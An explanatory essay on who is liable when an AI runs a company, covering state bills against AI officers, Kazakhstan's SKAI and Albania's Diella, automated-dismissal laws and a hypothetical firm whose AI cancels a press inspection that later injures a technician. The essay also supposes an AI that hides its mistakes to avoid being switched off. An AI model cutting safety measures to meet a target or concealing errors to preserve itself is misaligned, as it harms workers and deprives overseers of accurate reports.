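Some American legislators want the law to state explicitly that an AI cannot be a company officer. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, told News From The States that courts should find "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025, and there had been no more by June 2026. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it by the end of 2026. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* is a similar proposal.

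States have had more success with general laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists such laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2. Tennessee's legislature passed one in April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

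A ban on titles would be easy to get around. Marden, the imaginary toy company, could give the title to a person who signed whatever the AI decided. The liability provisions in Ohio's bill are more useful. They would make the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm, and the developer liable only for defects. Calling an AI "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse anyone. But the bill defines "owner" broadly enough to cover both a company and a contractor that runs the AI for it, and has no rule for dividing the cost between them.

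### A board seat in Kazakhstan and a ministry in Albania

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has given an AI called SKAI a formal seat on its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent director that has voting rights and analyses the fund's rules and the board's decisions since 2008. According to the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI joined on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the board's seven remaining meetings that year.

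SKAI seems to have little actual power. The fund's annual report describes AI as processing information and preparing recommendations to support decisions. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members, but not as one of the four independent ones. The government owns the fund, the prime minister chairs the board, and a human heads the management that carries out the board's decisions. One vote in eight can change a result only when the other seven members are almost evenly split.

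SKAI's legal status is also doubtful. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies has reserved board seats for natural persons, so SKAI's vote may have no legal effect unless an exception applies. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice, nevertheless described the board as "eight people". Fergana News asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. If SKAI voted for a disastrous investment, the seven human directors would have to answer for the decision.

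In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement. Diella had previously helped people use the government's online services. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister, rather than appointing the software as an ordinary one, so a human remained answerable to parliament. This arrangement is clearer than Kazakhstan's because it is clear that Rama is responsible if Diella causes harm.

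### When software dismisses a worker

Lawmakers have gone further in regulating automated dismissals than in regulating AI executives.

| Law | Whom it protects | Main rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | People whose data a company processes | No important decision by software alone, with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through apps | A human must decide on dismissals | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
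| EU AI Act, employment rules | Job applicants and workers | Human oversight and record-keeping | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Employees | No dismissal or discipline by software alone | Applies from 1 July 2027 |

An employer might have a person click "approve" to avoid a ban on decisions made by software alone. The EU's highest court made this workaround harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

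The Platform Work Directive (EUR-Lex) contains stronger protections. A platform must give a worker written reasons by the day a dismissal takes effect, and if the worker requests a review, it must respond within two weeks. Courts must be able to order the platform to hand over evidence. However, Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported that only four member states had implemented the directive on time. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, also lists Lithuania. The directive covers only digital labour platforms, so it would not apply to most shops and factories with an AI executive.

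The EU AI Act covers more employers. Annex III, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to choose recruits, decide on promotions and dismissals, or monitor workers. These rules were due in August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them by 16 months, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* adds that a system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences a decision that a human formally makes.

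California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson noted in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that no other American state had such a ban. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies primarily on software must have a human corroborate the decision, using evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the human can't, the employer can't use the software's output. Once someone shows that software played a part, the employer must prove it followed the rules. The dismissal at Andon Market, where people reviewed the AI's recommendation, would probably have complied. A related law requires employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

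The penalties in SB 947 are modest. An earlier version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let workers sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager an hour and costs $60, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty is above 12%. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which should deter large employers more than the $500 does.

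### One injury and five possible defendants

Suppose Marden appoints an AI to run the company. Somebody has to sign documents, so Marden also pays Ruth to be chief executive on paper. A contractor, the operator, connects the AI to Marden's systems and tells it to cut costs by 5%. The AI runs on a model from a large developer. In March the AI cancels the yearly inspection of a moulding press, which saves $20,000. In October the safety guard fails and the press crushes a visiting technician's hand.

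Marden is the easiest party to sue. American courts sometimes judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose that skipping the inspection raises the yearly chance of such an injury from 1% to 3%, and the injury costs $3 million. The expected harm rises by 0.02 × $3 million = $60,000, which is three times what Marden saved. The court can therefore find Marden careless without deciding whether a person or a machine made the mistake. If the technician were Marden's own employee, workers' compensation would normally pay without proof of fault, but it would pay less and usually prevent a lawsuit against Marden.

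The technician must also show that the missing inspection probably caused the injury. Of every three such injuries without an inspection, one would have happened anyway, so the probability that the cut caused this one is

(3% − 1%)/3% = 67%.

That passes the usual test of "more likely than not". Now suppose the press is older, and the risk is 3% with an inspection and 5% without. The AI's decision adds the same $60,000 of expected harm, but the probability falls to (5% − 3%)/5% = 40%. On these figures alone the technician would lose, so he would need physical evidence, such as a crack in the guard that any inspector would have noticed.

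| Party | Possible reason for liability | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Marden | Unsafe machinery | Cause is uncertain, or Marden can't afford the damages |
| Directors | No monitoring of safety | The claimant must prove bad faith, and damages go to Marden |
| Ruth | She approved the cut | She had little knowledge or control, and can't pay $3 million |
| Operator | It told the AI to cut costs without protecting safety spending | It may have owed the technician no legal duty |
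| Developer | The model was defective | The technician may be unable to identify a defect |

The directors' duty to monitor would do little for the technician, because they owe it to the company and its shareholders. If shareholders sued on Marden's behalf and won, the money would go to Marden. The shareholders would probably lose if the AI had written the safety reports and left out the cancelled inspection. The directors might have been careless to rely on those reports, but the shareholders would have to show bad faith, and many Delaware companies have charters that exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness.

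The developer can argue that the model did what the operator asked, and the operator can argue that a competent model would never have cancelled a safety inspection. To settle this, experts would need the exact model version, its instructions and the records it processed in March, but the developer may have withdrawn that version before the trial. In Europe, the law is changing in the technician's favour. A new directive treats software as a product and, for products sold after 9 December 2026, lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

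Criminal law has a different weakness. If the technician had died in Britain, prosecutors might charge Marden with corporate manslaughter. They would have to show that the way senior management ran the company was a substantial part of a gross failure. The 2007 act defines senior management as "persons" with significant roles in decisions, and an AI is not a person, so prosecutors would have to argue that the humans failed grossly by handing over the decisions. That would be harder if the AI had a good record. Health and safety law would be an easier route, since it can punish a company for exposing people to risk without proof that anyone intended to.

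### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We normally blame a machine's operator only if she could know and control what it would do. A machine that changes its own rules as it learns may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so neither meets this condition, and the machine can't take the blame itself. Most of today's AI models do not retrain themselves while in use, but nobody can predict all their decisions, so the argument still applies.

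Critics reply that people who choose to use an unpredictable system remain responsible for that choice. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argued that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to design these systems and how to assign responsibility for them. Marden's directors needed to foresee only that an AI told to save money might cut maintenance somewhere, not that it would cancel this inspection. In most such cases, somebody could have foreseen the general kind of harm and guarded against it.

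This reply is persuasive about who should pay, but less so about who deserves blame. Suppose Marden's board had tested the AI for a year, protected the maintenance budget and employed an independent safety inspector, and the AI had still caused an injury in a way no expert had thought of. The law could still make Marden pay. Punishing a particular person would be unfair, yet the technician might reasonably want more than money. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016. Freak accidents under human managers create the same problem, so AI would make it worse only if such cases became more common.

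Blame can also be divided among so many parties that none is held accountable. The directors trusted the operator, the operator trusted the developer, and Ruth trusted them all. Each made a small mistake, perhaps none bad enough for a court to punish. Large organisations had this problem long before AI, but an AI executive adds two outside firms, the operator and the developer, to those sharing the blame.

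### The person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that Uber's software had failed to identify Herzberg correctly and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been careless, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but she was the only one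 to face criminal charges for a failure that had several causes.

Ruth is in a weaker position than Vasquez, who could have braked, because the AI sends her far more decisions than she can check, and the cancelled inspection was one line in a list of savings. A rule that requires only a human signature would give the technician someone to blame but would not make the press safer.

The Platform Work Directive contains a partial remedy. It requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions and to give them the training and authority to overrule those decisions. Platforms may not punish them for doing so. A company with an AI executive could apply the same conditions to whoever signs the AI's decisions.

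### What replaces pay, dismissal and prison?

Human executives care about their money, jobs, reputations and freedom, so owners and courts can influence them by threatening to take these away. Such threats have no obvious effect on an AI. Switching an AI off prevents further harm, but the threat of being switched off deters it only if it wants to keep running. An AI that did want this might hide its mistakes, as the human chief executive does in Ferreira and Li's model. An AI's behaviour depends on its training, its instructions and the limits on what it can do, so incentives have to target the people who control these.

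Making the company pay is an obvious way to do this, but it works badly if the company has few assets. Suppose Marden has only $500,000. Skipping the inspection still saves it $20,000 and adds $60,000 of expected harm. But Marden can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected cost rises by only 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000, and it comes out $10,000 ahead. This is a realistic problem, since Skyfall set out to buy businesses for no more than $1 million each. Ohio's bill would let victims pursue a parent company that had deliberately left an AI subsidiary without enough money.

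Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that knew about the cancelled inspection would raise Marden's premium by at least $60,000, so the AI would have no financial reason to cancel it. But insurers have little data on AI executives, and they may learn of a cancelled inspection only after the accident. They also rely on losses being mostly independent, which they would not be if one model ran many of the insured companies. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. Delaware already lets a company use a bond that pays if its officers are dishonest, but a bond for an AI executive would have to cover errors as well.

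Strict liability makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless. The technician would no longer have to show that cancelling the inspection was unreasonable, though he would still have to prove that it caused his injury. Applying strict liability only to AI could backfire. Suppose human managers at a group of factories cause three serious injuries a year and an AI would cause two. If victims can prove carelessness in only one of the three human cases, the company pays for one injury a year under human managers and two under the AI. It would therefore keep the human managers, and more people would get hurt. A better rule would make the company liable for injuries from its machinery whether a human or an AI managed it.

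Money paid by a company may still not worry the individuals who chose the AI, but a named responsible person would have something of her own at stake. In British banks, each senior manager already answers to regulators for a defined part of the business. In 2018 TSB Bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and failures in the move left many of them unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not written the faulty software, but he had failed to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier, which was part of his job.

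The same approach could work for an AI executive if the responsible person can see its decisions, change its instructions and stop it without asking the supplier, and has enough time and staff to do so. Her liability should depend on whether she took reasonable steps, because nobody competent would accept the job if it meant answering for every mistake the AI made. Ruth would not qualify, so Marden would have to give her more authority or give the responsibility to a director who already has that authority.
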